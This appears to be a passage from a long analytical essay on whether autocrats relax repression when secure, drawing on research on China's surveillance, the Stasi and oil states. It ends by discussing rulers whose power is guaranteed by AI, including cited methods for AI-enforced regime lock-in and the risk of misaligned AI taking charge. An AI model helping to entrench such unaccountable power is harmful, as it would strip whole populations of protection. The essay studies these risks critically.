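Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, looks more secure than any of his predecessors since Mao. Courts sentenced two of the most powerful politicians outside his circle to life in prison, Bo Xilai in 2013 and Zhou Yongkang in 2015. In 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms. The economy was far larger than in 1978, and the party had no organised opponents.

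Repression in China still increased. Chinese courts convicted 1,419 people of endangering state security or taking part in terrorism in 2015, up from 712 in 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2016). Prosecutors charged at least a dozen lawyers and activists after a nationwide sweep in July 2015. The conviction figures combine two kinds of offence, and China had suffered several deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014, so some of the increase may reflect real violence. Such violence cannot explain why the authorities also prosecuted three activists who had distributed writings about ending dictatorship peacefully. From 2017 the government detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in the Xinjiang region, around a million of them by many estimates.

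O'Brien suggests that the growing repression shows the party has real, and possibly justified, concerns about its stability. This reasoning is circular if the repression is the only evidence of fear. He has some independent evidence, because many of the local officials he interviewed seemed barely in control. But their worries reveal little about Xi's, because a protest that doesn't threaten the government in Beijing can still ruin a local official's career.

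Xi may be secure and still believe that relaxing would be dangerous. Soon after he took over, he told officials that the Soviet party had collapsed partly because its members lost their convictions. A leader who learned this from Gorbachev would estimate p0 as very high even if the country were quiet. Or Xi may simply want more control, like Wintrobe's totalitarian.

The Kim family has ruled North Korea for even longer, since 1948, and has never made a lasting reduction in repression either.

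### Leaders' job security across countries

Hungary, Taiwan, China under Xi and North Korea are also hand-picked cases. A fairer test includes countries whether or not repression fell. In *Conflict Processes and Courts*, Ritter (2010) used 1,847 observations from around the world between 1990 and 2004. Ritter measured leaders' security with a 0-to-12 index of government stability, which combines the government's unity, legislative strength and popular support. Ritter separately estimated the chance that any repression or dissent occurred and how severe repression was when it occurred.

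The chance of repression or dissent fell from nearly 0.9 under the least stable governments to just under 0.7 under the most stable. But the severity of repression rose by almost 10 per cent, which Ritter compares to the difference between censorship and sending police or soldiers to control crowds. Ritter's 2014 article, the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

Ritter explains the pattern with a formal model. A vulnerable leader has to save his resources for the supporters who keep him in office, while a secure leader can use his for coercion. Opponents know this, so they challenge a secure leader less often, and he has more reason to bargain with them before a damaging fight begins. If a fight does begin, he represses more severely. The 1962 Novocherkassk shooting fits the model well, because it happened under a leader who faced few open challenges.

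The two effects partly cancel out. If severity under the least stable government is 1, expected repression falls from 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to about 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77, or by roughly 14 per cent. Soviet political convictions fell by about 97 per cent in four years. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that greater security could explain only a small part of a fall that large.

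Even the 14 per cent may be weak evidence about autocrats. The data include democracies, and a government can score well on the index because people like it. The first estimate covers dissent as well as repression, so it could fall simply because fewer people protested, whether from contentment or fear.

*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, uses new data on the concentration of power in autocracies and finds that repression increases as a leader gathers more power. This fits Xi and Mohammed bin Salman. The finding does not directly test the instrumental view, because a leader with few rivals may still fear what would happen to him if he lost power. Repression could also be how he took power from others, as in Saudi Arabia.

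### Necessary, helpful and inseparable conditions

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of those combinations. Hungary and Taiwan add two or three more. These cases are enough to reject some claims, but any list of necessary conditions remains provisional.

Two conditions look necessary for a lasting relaxation. First, rulers must not face an immediate threat that they think only force can stop. The Hungarian uprising, the protests of 1989, ETA's attacks and Iran's war with the Gulf states all led to more repression. The regime does not have to be secure, however. Qaboos and Chiang Ching-kuo both relaxed repression while their opponents were gaining ground, and both thought they had something better than force. Second, the regime must have another way to keep power. Every regime that relaxed had one, such as oil money, economic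 growth, a foreign protector, police warnings or a party that expected to win elections. Both conditions are easy to meet, and many regimes that meet them never relax.

An autocracy can relax repression without a secure ruler, and Xi's China suggests that having one is not enough. The ruler's security probably did help in Spain and Hungary, where the men who had ordered the killing stayed in power and later freed most of their prisoners.

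A new leader also helps, especially after a ruler as violent as Stalin or Mao, but killing also fell under Franco, Kádár and Chiang Kai-shek while they remained in power. High costs made releasing prisoners more attractive in Spain, and foreign opinion affected the timing in Hungary. The effect of needing willing labour or skills is harder to judge. This need clearly changed economic policy in China, but nobody has shown that it led to the release of many political prisoners.

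When a dictator dies, several things change at once, and historians cannot tell from these cases which change reduced repression. In the Soviet Union and China, the dictator's death brought in new leaders, ended a terror that had threatened the elite itself, and let officials abandon campaigns that many of them no longer believed in. Spain shows that repression can fall without a new leader or a frightened elite, but the regime there had never waged a campaign against its own elite like Stalin's or Mao's. To find out which change mattered, historians would need a case in which a dictator who had terrorised his colleagues stopped while still in power, or one in which he died and his successors went on killing one another.

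## What better surveillance has done to repression so far

The effects of surveillance technology are easier to isolate than those of a dictator's death. The Chinese government, for example, gave similar police systems to different counties in different years. If rulers repress only as much as they need to, better means of control might lead them to use less force.

### Less, better-aimed and less visible repression

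Suppose a government arrests 1,000 people a year for political reasons, and only 100 of them were organising any opposition. Once the police have better tools, the government might do any of the following:

- Repress less, by arresting 300 people and leaving the other 700 alone.
- Aim better, by still arresting 1,000 people, 600 of whom were organising opposition.
- Repress less visibly, by arresting 300 people and secretly getting 700 others dismissed from their jobs.

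A government could report 300 arrests either because it repressed less or because it hid its repression. Repression can also become better targeted while the total number of victims rises.

### Why cheaper tools can increase repression

Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a government and an opposition group that each choose how much effort to make, without seeing the other's choice. The government's effort, r, gives it a probability S(r) of stopping the group before it can organise. If that fails, the group's effort, p, gives it a probability G(p) of bringing the government down. The government therefore falls with probability

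[1 − S(r)] × G(p)

Technology makes work easier for both sides, since the police can search phones and the opposition can use them to arrange protests. The government does more surveillance, both because it is easier and because an opposition that can organise more easily is more dangerous. The opposition may organise more or less than before, because organising is easier but more likely to fail.

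To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose S(r) = r and G(p) = p. Effort reduces the government's payoff by k × r²/2 and the opposition's by c × p²/2, where k and c both start at 2.

| Situation | Chance that the government stops the group from organising | Opposition's effort | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| Repression costs half as much | 33% | 0.33 | 22% |
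| Organising costs half as much | 33% | 0.67 | 44% |
| Both cost half as much | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |

Preventive repression increases in every case, even when the technology helps only the opposition. But the government does not always become safer, so Dragu and Lupu expect autocrats to block technology that only makes organising easier.

Violence may fall as surveillance improves. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) explains that governments tend to use mass killing and torture against people who have already mobilised. If surveillance stops people from mobilising, there are fewer such people to kill or torture, and a government can look milder because it controls its subjects more closely.

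### Arrests and violence

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) tracks about 3,000 Chinese counties and urban districts through the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. The project's first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

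About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had completed this phase by 2005, and about 280 had not. In the next two years, counties in the early prefectures raised their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6 per cent more than counties in the other prefectures. Two other statistical methods gave differences of 3.6 and 6.9 per cent. This spending also pays for ordinary policing, so it is weak evidence of political repression.

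The arrest figures are more direct evidence. In the second phase, about 660 counties tried out networks of street cameras, in three waves that took effect between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared them with the remaining counties, using 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017 in a database kept by a US congressional commission. Counties with cameras detained about 0.1 more people a year than he would otherwise have expected. The average for all counties was 0.13, so he describes this as almost a doubling. The increase remained when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression was heaviest.

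By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance, but he cannot tell which from his data. A supporter of the instrumental view could say that the police relaxed because they had already defeated the dissidents, but even then the relaxation came only after several years of extra arrests.

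Xu explains the arrests by arguing that a ruler who cannot identify his most determined opponents has to buy the goodwill of the whole public, while one who can identify them finds it cheaper to lock them up. The budgets fit this explanation: after the first phase, annual welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county in the early prefectures, while security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more. Counties with street cameras also produced 4.7 per cent less grain than expected, which Xu treats as a sign that officials were neglecting farmers. This result is less convincing because these counties may have been urbanising faster, which could also have affected arrests.

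*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) tested whether digital control replaces violence, using data on autocracies from 2001 to 2017. Its index of digital repression combines expert ratings of six practices, including internet filtering and social media monitoring. When a country's score rose, torture and political killings also tended to rise. Frantz and her colleagues argue that better information makes violence less risky for a government, because the government can attack the people it fears without provoking everyone else. Egypt's government, for example, reportedly put spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

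This is evidence against the idea that digital tools make violence unnecessary, but it is not very strong. Only one of the six practices is surveillance, and most of the others are forms of censorship. The main ratings of digital repression and of violence also come from the same project, so experts who thought a government was getting worse may have marked it down on both. A new threat to the government could also have caused both increases.

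Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe how mass surveillance and the suppression of civil rights both intensified in China between 2012 and 2020. Xi Jinping was also tightening control in many other ways during those years, so surveillance may have been more a result of his policy than a cause of it.

### Protest and policing

There is better evidence that surveillance reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial recognition software. Purchases rose in the quarter after unrest. This made it hard to test whether the software worked, because the places with the most unrest bought the most software.

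To get round this, the researchers used the weather, which affects the likelihood of unrest for reasons unrelated to police software. In prefectures where the police's stock of facial recognition from earlier purchases was one standard deviation larger, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that policing was responsible. The result for facial recognition without cameras is less certain, since two of the four estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

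Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the software, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks. Having fewer new officers on the street does not show that the state relaxed repression, because Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, not arrests. The police may have prevented protests by detaining the organisers first.

Frantz and colleagues found that, across autocracies, a one-unit rise in their index reduced the chance of any protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 per cent.

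Newer research qualifies these findings. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper on China, attributes inconsistent results in earlier work partly to treating all digital surveillance as one thing. It distinguishes visible cameras, which make people restrain themselves or move elsewhere, from algorithms, which help the police identify people and intervene. The title suggests that the algorithms matter more, which agrees with Beraja and colleagues' finding that cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes people in China more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect fades as they get used to it. The older finding that facial recognition helps the police prevent protest still looks plausible, but it should not be extended to all cameras.

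### Whether the aim improved

The police might have arrested more bystanders as well as more activists, so a rise in arrests of activists does not prove that their targeting improved. Xu reports that 82 per cent of the detentions in his data concerned political offences such as speech and association. But the data came from lists compiled by human rights groups that were looking for political prisoners, so people detained by mistake would often be missing.

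Two other comparisons are more useful because they distinguish targeted from indiscriminate repression. Frantz and colleagues cite research by Anita Gohdes on Syria, where the government repressed people more selectively where it could monitor the internet. Xu cites Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon's comparison of Communist Bulgaria with Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Bulgaria's secret police replaced mass repression with surveillance and targeted repression once they could collect more detailed information about individuals. Better information may have reduced repression in Bulgaria, although the end of Stalinism across Eastern Europe probably contributed too.

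Better surveillance can also lead a state to treat more kinds of people as enemies. During the mass detentions in Xinjiang, the police there had some of the most intensive surveillance in the world. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that a police data system in the region flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as rarely using their front door. To check whether something similar could explain his results, Xu left out the roughly one-tenth of arrests that involved the internet, and the increase in arrests remained.

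Some technology makes repression easier without giving the police any information about their targets. In *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, Gehlbach discusses a working paper by Sultan Mehmood, Yaroslav Prokhorskoy and Hans-Joachim Voth that uses county records from 1920 to 1940. Longwave radio travels better over some kinds of ground than others, so some counties happened to get a stronger signal. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were about 40 per cent more arrests, and the state executed a 20 per cent higher share of the people arrested. Together, these figures imply about 68 per cent more executions (1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68).

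Mehmood and his co-authors argue that radio made repression easier to coordinate and monitor, but it did not make the police more accurate. After Stalin's death, the authorities reversed substantially more sentences in areas with stronger signals. Mehmood and his co-authors take this as evidence that the additional repression often hit the wrong people. This would fit the information model of Stalin's terror, in which a dictator with poor information punishes more innocent people. Gehlbach is not sure that the people later cleared were any less "guilty" than the rest. His doubt seems justified, because Soviet officials often decided for political reasons whom to rehabilitate.

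The secret police also found fewer recruits where the signal was stronger, and their officers there were more likely to lose their posts.

### Repression that is harder to see

East Germany changed its methods of repression well before the digital age. In the 1950s the state used arrests and harsh public trials against many of its opponents. By the 1970s its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, relied more on *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), which a 1976 directive set out in detail. Officers spread rumours about a person's private life, arranged failures at work and made friends suspect one another. Some broke into homes just to move things around. Victims often could not prove, or even be sure, that the state was behind their troubles.

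Foreign opinion was probably one reason for the change. East Germany wanted Western loans, had joined the United Nations in 1973, and in 1975 had signed the Helsinki agreement, which included human rights commitments, so political trials had become more embarrassing. Courts still imprisoned people, many of them for trying to leave the country, and West Germany paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners between the early 1960s and 1989.

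Covert harassment required many people. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, reports that the Stasi had almost 100,000 regular employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million. Its staff had roughly doubled since the early 1970s. The paper also mentions estimates of 500,000 to two million informants. Those are probably too high, since a working paper by the same authors gives one spy for every 66 citizens, or about 240,000 employees and informants together.

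The East German government was safer in the 1970s than in 1953, when Soviet troops had to put down a workers' uprising. Soviet troops were still in the country, and most Western states now recognised it, yet the government expanded its secret police. A supporter of the instrumental view could answer that closer contact with West Germany had created a new danger, because more visitors and broadcasts were reaching East Germans.

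With digital tools, governments can hide repression using fewer employees. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, ran an experiment with college students in two regions of China and found that digital surveillance damaged trust between people less than surveillance by human watchers did. He argues that people find it less offensive because nobody physically intrudes on their lives. Governments can also punish people without arresting them, so the punishment would not appear in a count of political prisoners. In 2004 Venezuela's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez, and distributed them to officials in a searchable program. According to research that Xu cites in his study of Chinese counties, the earnings of the people on the list then fell by 5 per cent and their employment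 rate by 1.3 percentage points.

### Why threatened rulers are a poor guide to secure ones

Surveillance seems to help governments find opponents earlier and so target repression better, although the evidence comes from only a few countries. Repression can also become less visible, as it did in East Germany and Venezuela. There is very little evidence that better surveillance tools lead to less repression, and Bulgaria is the only case here that suggests they do.

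Governments often adopt these tools when they are worried, so this evidence does not settle what a fully secure ruler would do. Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest. Cambodia's government blocked Facebook for a time in August 2013, amid protests over a fraudulent election, and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet in 2014. The government also used force. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, but the government was in real danger when it acted.

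In China, local officials also make many of the decisions about repression, and their careers depend on keeping order. A county leader has reason to detain a petitioner even if the leaders in Beijing feel safe.

The tools have not clearly made rulers secure either. Frantz and colleagues found that autocracies with more digital repression were somewhat less likely to collapse than others. But when a given regime increased its digital repression over time, there was no measurable effect on its risk of collapse.

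Dragu and Lupu's model helps explain why cheap surveillance and a ruler's security in power can have opposite effects on repression. In the last row of the table, where both sides' efforts cost half as much as before, the government stops the opposition from organising 50 per cent of the time. If costs stay the same but an opposition that does organise becomes only a tenth as likely to win for any given effort, the government makes so little effort that it stops the opposition only about 1 per cent of the time. Existing surveillance mainly makes it cheaper to stop people from organising and does less to protect a ruler from those who organise anyway, so he still has a reason to watch everyone. The model assumes that the government wants only to stay in power, so it cannot predict what a secure ruler would do if he valued obedience for its own sake.

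## Whether security guaranteed by AI would bring relaxation

Every ruler so far has depended on other people to protect him. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders, and colleagues can have a leader arrested, as Beria's did in 1953. Under AI-guaranteed security, which is hypothetical, AI systems would do the work of soldiers, police and officials and make it practically impossible to remove the ruler. No ruler has such security today, and AI may never be reliable enough to provide it. A ruler who had it might still feel threatened, but this section assumes that he is safe and knows it.

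### The hopeful case

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a person using AI to seize control of the world with AI systems seizing it for themselves. He notes that ruthless people often treat others badly because they gain something by it. Someone who already ruled the world, with advanced technology and material abundance, would have less to gain from harming people, and might therefore behave more morally once secure in power.

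Davidson offers this only as a qualification and leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse. People differ enormously in kindness, and those willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy). Some people also hurt others out of sadism or revenge, and being safe does not remove those motives.

A more optimistic argument appeared in 2026 in online debates about AI safety. It starts from the belief that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that competing for power makes them worse. Past rulers risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they lost power. They also got bad information from subordinates. In 1959, for example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and his region slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed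 afterwards.

A ruler with AI-guaranteed security would have no rivals to fear, an honest and very capable adviser, and more wealth than he could use. Russian landowners kept their serfs poor mainly because freeing them would have been expensive, but this ruler could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. Optimists expect decades or centuries of safety and honest criticism to make most people in his position better. The argument's main proponent puts the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent, but admits this is very uncertain. The proponent would still prefer that nobody built such systems yet, and argues mainly that spreading them among many people, who could each use them to invent new weapons, would be more dangerous.

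Some evidence on past dictators supports the optimists. Franco and Kádár both became milder in office after ordering many executions. In Egorov and Sonin's model, violent leaders keep killing because they fear a vengeful successor, and AI-guaranteed security could remove that fear. However, nothing suggests that power had improved Franco's character. He approved five executions less than two months before he died.

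### Power over people who cannot resist

Critics of the optimistic argument reply that people have usually fared worse when they had less power over their rulers. They cite King Leopold II, who governed Belgium under a constitution and treated Belgians fairly well. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo, where his agents killed, mutilated and starved huge numbers of people to obtain rubber. His character cannot explain the difference, because he ruled both countries at the same time. The critics also cite the early United States, which had little need for Native Americans' labour but wanted their land and drove them off it.

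Optimists answer that no ruler in history has been truly secure, and that greed explains both examples. They argue that Leopold wanted money and the settlers wanted land, whereas a ruler with advanced AI could have anything he wanted without robbing anyone. This argument is stronger for rubber than for land. AI might make most goods very cheap, but it cannot copy a particular valley or stretch of coast, and a ruler who wanted one might still evict the people living there. Leopold was also safe from the Congolese, who could not have removed him from his throne in Brussels, and this did not make him treat them any better.

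The claim that no past ruler was truly secure also weakens the optimists' own case, because Franco and Kádár then don't count as secure either, and the argument has to rest on psychology. The psychological evidence is indirect, because nobody has studied people with unlimited and permanent power.

Critics also doubt that an AI adviser would restrain the ruler. Rulers have usually preferred advisers who agree with them, and he could choose an AI that agreed with him. Optimists concede that he could order his AI to flatter him, but point out that fooling himself this way would be harder than ordinary self-deception because he would remember giving the order. He might also never ask for moral advice, since a comfortable person with endless entertainment has little reason to question how he lives.

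### Threat and information

AI-guaranteed security would permanently remove the threat to rulers that led to the Soviet arrests of 1957, the killings in Beijing in 1989 and Bahrain's crackdown in 2026. A million people could fill the capital's main square without endangering the ruler. This is the strongest reason to expect relaxation, because repression rose with the threat in nearly all the historical cases.

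Better information should also reduce repression, at least in the model that Gregory and colleagues use to explain Stalin's terror. In the earlier example of a country of 1,000 people, the less secure dictator removed 111 people even with good police, and about half were innocent. With perfect information, he would remove 53 people, all of them enemies. If AI guaranteed his security, he could tolerate any number of enemies, so he would remove nobody.

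In the model, the dictator punishes people only to stay in power. A ruler who punished disloyalty for its own sake would use perfect information to find everyone who disliked him, including people who had never said so. Stalin's police could not read private thoughts, and many people who hated the regime survived by keeping quiet. An AI system that inferred opinions from people's messages, purchases and facial expressions could identify such people even if they kept quiet.

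### When repression costs nothing

The cost of repression has sometimes restrained rulers, as it did Franco when his prisons overflowed. AI guards, judges and interrogators would need no wages, and there would always be enough of them. A ruler who could shut a person out of every bank, shop and train might not even need prisons.

The threshold rule has so far treated any satisfaction a ruler gets from repressing as a reduction in its cost. With both danger and cost close to zero, it is clearer to write this satisfaction separately, as v:

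(p0 − p1) × L + v > c

Here v is positive if the ruler enjoys obedience or thinks that persecution serves a good cause, and negative if he dislikes cruelty. These invented numbers show what happens as danger and cost disappear:

| Ruler | Value of added safety, (p0 − p1) × L | v | Cost, c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened, with human police | 6 | 1 | 4 | Represses |
| Safe, with human police | 0 | 1 | 4 | Relaxes |
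| Safe, with AI police | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Represses |
| Safe, with AI police, dislikes cruelty | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | Relaxes |

The first three rows could describe the same ruler at different times. He mildly enjoys persecution, and once he is safe, only the cost of human police restrains him. When AI removes that cost, he represses again, although he is as safe as before. Past relaxations are therefore a poor guide to how rulers would behave under AI-guaranteed security, because those earlier rulers still had to pay for repression. With neither danger nor cost to consider, a ruler's choice depends only on whether v is positive or negative.

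Even if removing the ruler were practically impossible, the tiny remaining risk could make low-cost repression worthwhile to him if he had enough to lose. Suppose that repression lowered his chance of losing power by only 0.01 percentage points, but that medical advances let him expect to rule for centuries, so that L was 10,000. Repression would then be worth 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 to him, ten times what it cost.

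### What a ruler wants besides safety

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, argues that v was large and positive in the worst regimes of the twentieth century. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians, he writes, but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used it mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. Few people want to change that much, so these governments threatened harsh punishments and carried them out on a massive scale to make the threats believable. They also isolated or killed many people who could not change, such as aristocrats, who could not acquire working-class parents, and Jews, who could not become "Aryans".

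Two years later Caplan argued on Econlib (2010), an economics website, that the Soviet regime was most stable when its leaders behaved worst. In his view it fell because Gorbachev's generation was too mild, and Stalin would have saved it by murdering a few million people. This is compatible with the chapter if Stalin used much more violence than he needed and Gorbachev much less. But if keeping power can require millions of deaths, the share of the violence that served only to remake people is smaller than the chapter suggests.

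If Caplan is right that totalitarian violence serves mainly to remake people and only secondarily to keep the ruler secure, security guaranteed by AI would leave the main reason for it in place. But AI might also reduce the need to remake people. Stalin and Mao wanted disciplined workers and collective farmers partly to build up industry, and a ruler whose machines did all the work could get the same output even if the population ignored him.

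A ruler could repress people without being a sadist. Khrushchev seems to have persecuted the churches because he believed in communism. A ruler who wished his subjects well might ban a religion he thought harmful, or try to "cure" gay people. The optimists' 1 to 10 per cent covers rulers with exceptionally little empathy or a taste for cruelty, but well-meaning people who want to correct others are far more common. Optimists expect such a ruler to see his mistakes after enough reflection, but Mao was still launching mass campaigns after many years in power.

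A secure ruler might also want admiration. Many people in no physical danger still worry about what others think of them, and a ruler who did could punish mockery long after it had stopped threatening him. Some rulers do seem to lose interest in praise once they have to enforce it, as optimists expect, but Stalin kept his cult of personality going until he died.

### Labour and the oil parallel

Rulers have made concessions because they needed people to work, as with household farming in China and the lower Soviet work quotas of December 1956. If AI systems and robots did all the work, a strike would not hurt the ruler. But he would also have no reason to force anyone to work, and forced labour caused much of the suffering in Stalin's camps and Leopold's Congo.

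Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, compare a state that gets its income from AI with one that gets it from oil. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people produce wealth, and they can threaten those in power through votes or revolts. Oil weakens the first reason, and AI could remove both. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* describes how the ruler of an oil-rich country can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil and pay security forces to protect him, which leaves him little incentive to provide education, safety or civil rights. With advanced AI, he would not need the contractors or the security forces either.

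Oil states differ in how they treat their people. The Intelligence Curse, the website that carries Drago and Laine's essays, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

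Eibl and Hertog attribute the Gulf's welfare states to credible threats of revolt. Oman fits this explanation well, since Sultan Qaboos built schools and clinics while he was fighting the rebels in Dhofar. If they are right, he was generous because he feared revolt, and AI-guaranteed security would remove that fear. Drago and Laine add that a regime that had bought off its people could go back to repressing them, and that AI surveillance and autonomous drones would make uprisings hopeless. Norway's good use of its oil money offers little hope to people living under an autocrat, because Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil.

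The oil parallel explains neglect better than repression. Failing to build schools is not repression in the sense used here. In Equatorial Guinea neglect and repression go together, but its president relies on human soldiers and could still lose power. Hungry crowds would not endanger a ruler whose security was guaranteed by AI, so he would not need to feed or repress them to stay in power.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the outcome better or worse:

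- Oil runs out, so oil states have some reason to develop other industries and the skills of their people. AI would not run out.
- An AI economy could grow so large that 1 per cent of its output would make everybody comfortable. A ruler who cared about his subjects only slightly might spend that much.
- An AI system loses much of its value when a competitor builds a better one. A ruler with competitors might have to reinvest nearly everything, and would have little left to give away.

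Gulf rulers have used co-optation as an alternative to force because they needed people to accept their rule. If that acceptance no longer mattered, welfare would become charity. People could live well on it, but they could do nothing if the ruler stopped paying.

### Officials and soldiers

A ruler who needs other people to carry out his orders has to worry about what those people want. Stalin's successors limited the police to protect themselves, and ordinary people benefited too. A ruler with AI police would have no colleagues powerful enough to demand such limits. The absence of such colleagues may be the greatest loss for his subjects, because the Soviet elite's bargain to limit the police probably explains more of the relaxation than the rulers' security does.

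Replacing human officials with AI would have some good effects too. A ruler whose generals cannot overthrow him has no reason to purge them. Officials have also often repressed more than their leaders wanted. The KGB's arrests in 1957 went so far that they alarmed the leadership, and Chinese county officials detain petitioners to protect their own careers. AI systems that followed orders exactly would not repress more than the ruler wanted. Dictators in Egorov and Sonin's model prefer mediocre advisers because they are more loyal, but an AI adviser could be both competent and loyal.

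Human officials have also softened or questioned harsh policies. Officials in one Chinese county let even the two badly rated villagers lose their class labels, and a Soviet colonel objected to prosecutions over ballot papers. AI systems could show the same leniency only if someone had designed them to, and a ruler who wanted complete obedience would presumably have that leniency removed.

### The end of succession

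Stalin's terror and Mao's campaigns ended only after they died. In extracts from the same chapter, published on Econlib (2005), Caplan describes succession as the main weakness of totalitarian regimes and concludes that the most dangerous technology would be one that helped solve this problem. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

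In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a discussion of the treatise inside George Orwell's *1984*, Caplan explains why dictators' successors tend to be milder. Revolutions favour bloodthirsty, risk-taking believers, but a stable regime attracts cautious careerists who are less willing to kill. One of his readers suggests another reason: the first dictator gets rid of anyone as ruthless as himself, so only milder people are left when he dies. Caplan thinks that hereditary rule selects least for a love of power. North Korea's ruling family is an exception so far, since its two successions have not brought lasting relaxation.

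AI could end this turnover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to keep a regime's aims unchanged for millions of years. They describe several methods that could work together:

1. The regime stores its aims in AI systems that can apply them to new situations. If scientists learn to copy human brains digitally, it could preserve the ruler's own mind and ask it what to do.
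2. It keeps copies in many places and uses error correction, so that no local accident can alter or destroy them.
3. Before an important decision, it starts up a fresh copy with the original aims, which can judge whether the working systems have drifted away from them.
4. AI systems take over the army, the police and the administration, so no human supporters are in a position to join a coup.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* likewise argues that because AI systems do not die, they could keep an oppressive regime in place for millennia. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that this would be feasible. They think it possible that almost nobody would want to lock in aims permanently. They also warn that if people fail to make AI systems follow the intended aims, the systems may end up in charge.

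*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if people did not age. Ageing by itself may make little difference because most dictators fall for other reasons, such as coups, revolts and invasions. AI-guaranteed security would remove those threats, leaving death as almost the only thing that could end a dictator's rule, and medical progress might then prevent that too.

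A mild permanent ruler might last just as long as a cruel one. Turnover gives a country repeated chances to escape a terrible ruler, though it sometimes removes a decent one. Succession has sometimes made things worse, as when Mohammed bin Salman replaced a cousin as crown prince and tightened political control in Saudi Arabia. Without turnover, the first ruler's character matters far more, and Davidson has good reason to think that people who seize power are worse than average.

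Mao launched the Cultural Revolution partly because he feared that his successors would abandon his policies. If AI had guaranteed that they could not, he might have thought it unnecessary. But such a guarantee could itself require repression. Finnveden and his co-authors note that an institution determined to keep its aims unchanged could, as an extreme measure, prevent any reasoning that might change them. They are discussing AI systems, but a ruler could apply the same precaution to people and ban philosophy, foreign books or new religions, even if no one could remove him.

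### Foreign opinion

Criticism from abroad had modest effects in the historical cases. It probably helped persuade Franco to spare the six men condemned to death in Burgos, and Kádár released prisoners in exchange for better treatment at the United Nations. An international campaign pushed Leopold to give up the Congo in 1908. All three rulers wanted something from other countries, such as trade, loans or respectability.

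If AI made one country rich and impossible to invade, its ruler would need much less from other governments. Sanctions would hurt him only if he still had to import computer chips or raw materials. If he ruled the whole world, he would have no foreign opinion to consider.

People can also compare their own country with others. Caplan argues that totalitarian states must expose their future leaders to the outside world or fall behind their rivals, and that this contact undermines the leaders' beliefs. Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in the West were richer and happier. A regime whose AI systems kept it ahead would not have to send anyone abroad, and under a world government there would be no other country to compare with. Caplan therefore considers world government the greatest political danger.

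A ruler with powerful rivals, however, is not secure. If several rulers each had advanced AI, they would fear one another, and the optimistic argument that security leads rulers to relax repression would no longer apply. Critics add that the rulers who spent least on their people would have the most left for weapons, so competition would favour them. A single world ruler would not face this pressure, but he would also have no foreign critics.

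### Whether total surveillance is relaxation

Whether repression would relax also depends on how AI would keep the ruler safe. If it protected only him and his machines, people could publish attacks on him, form parties and march on his palace, but they could not remove him. If he stopped punishing them for doing these things, that would be a deep relaxation, even though they would still have no say in who ruled them.

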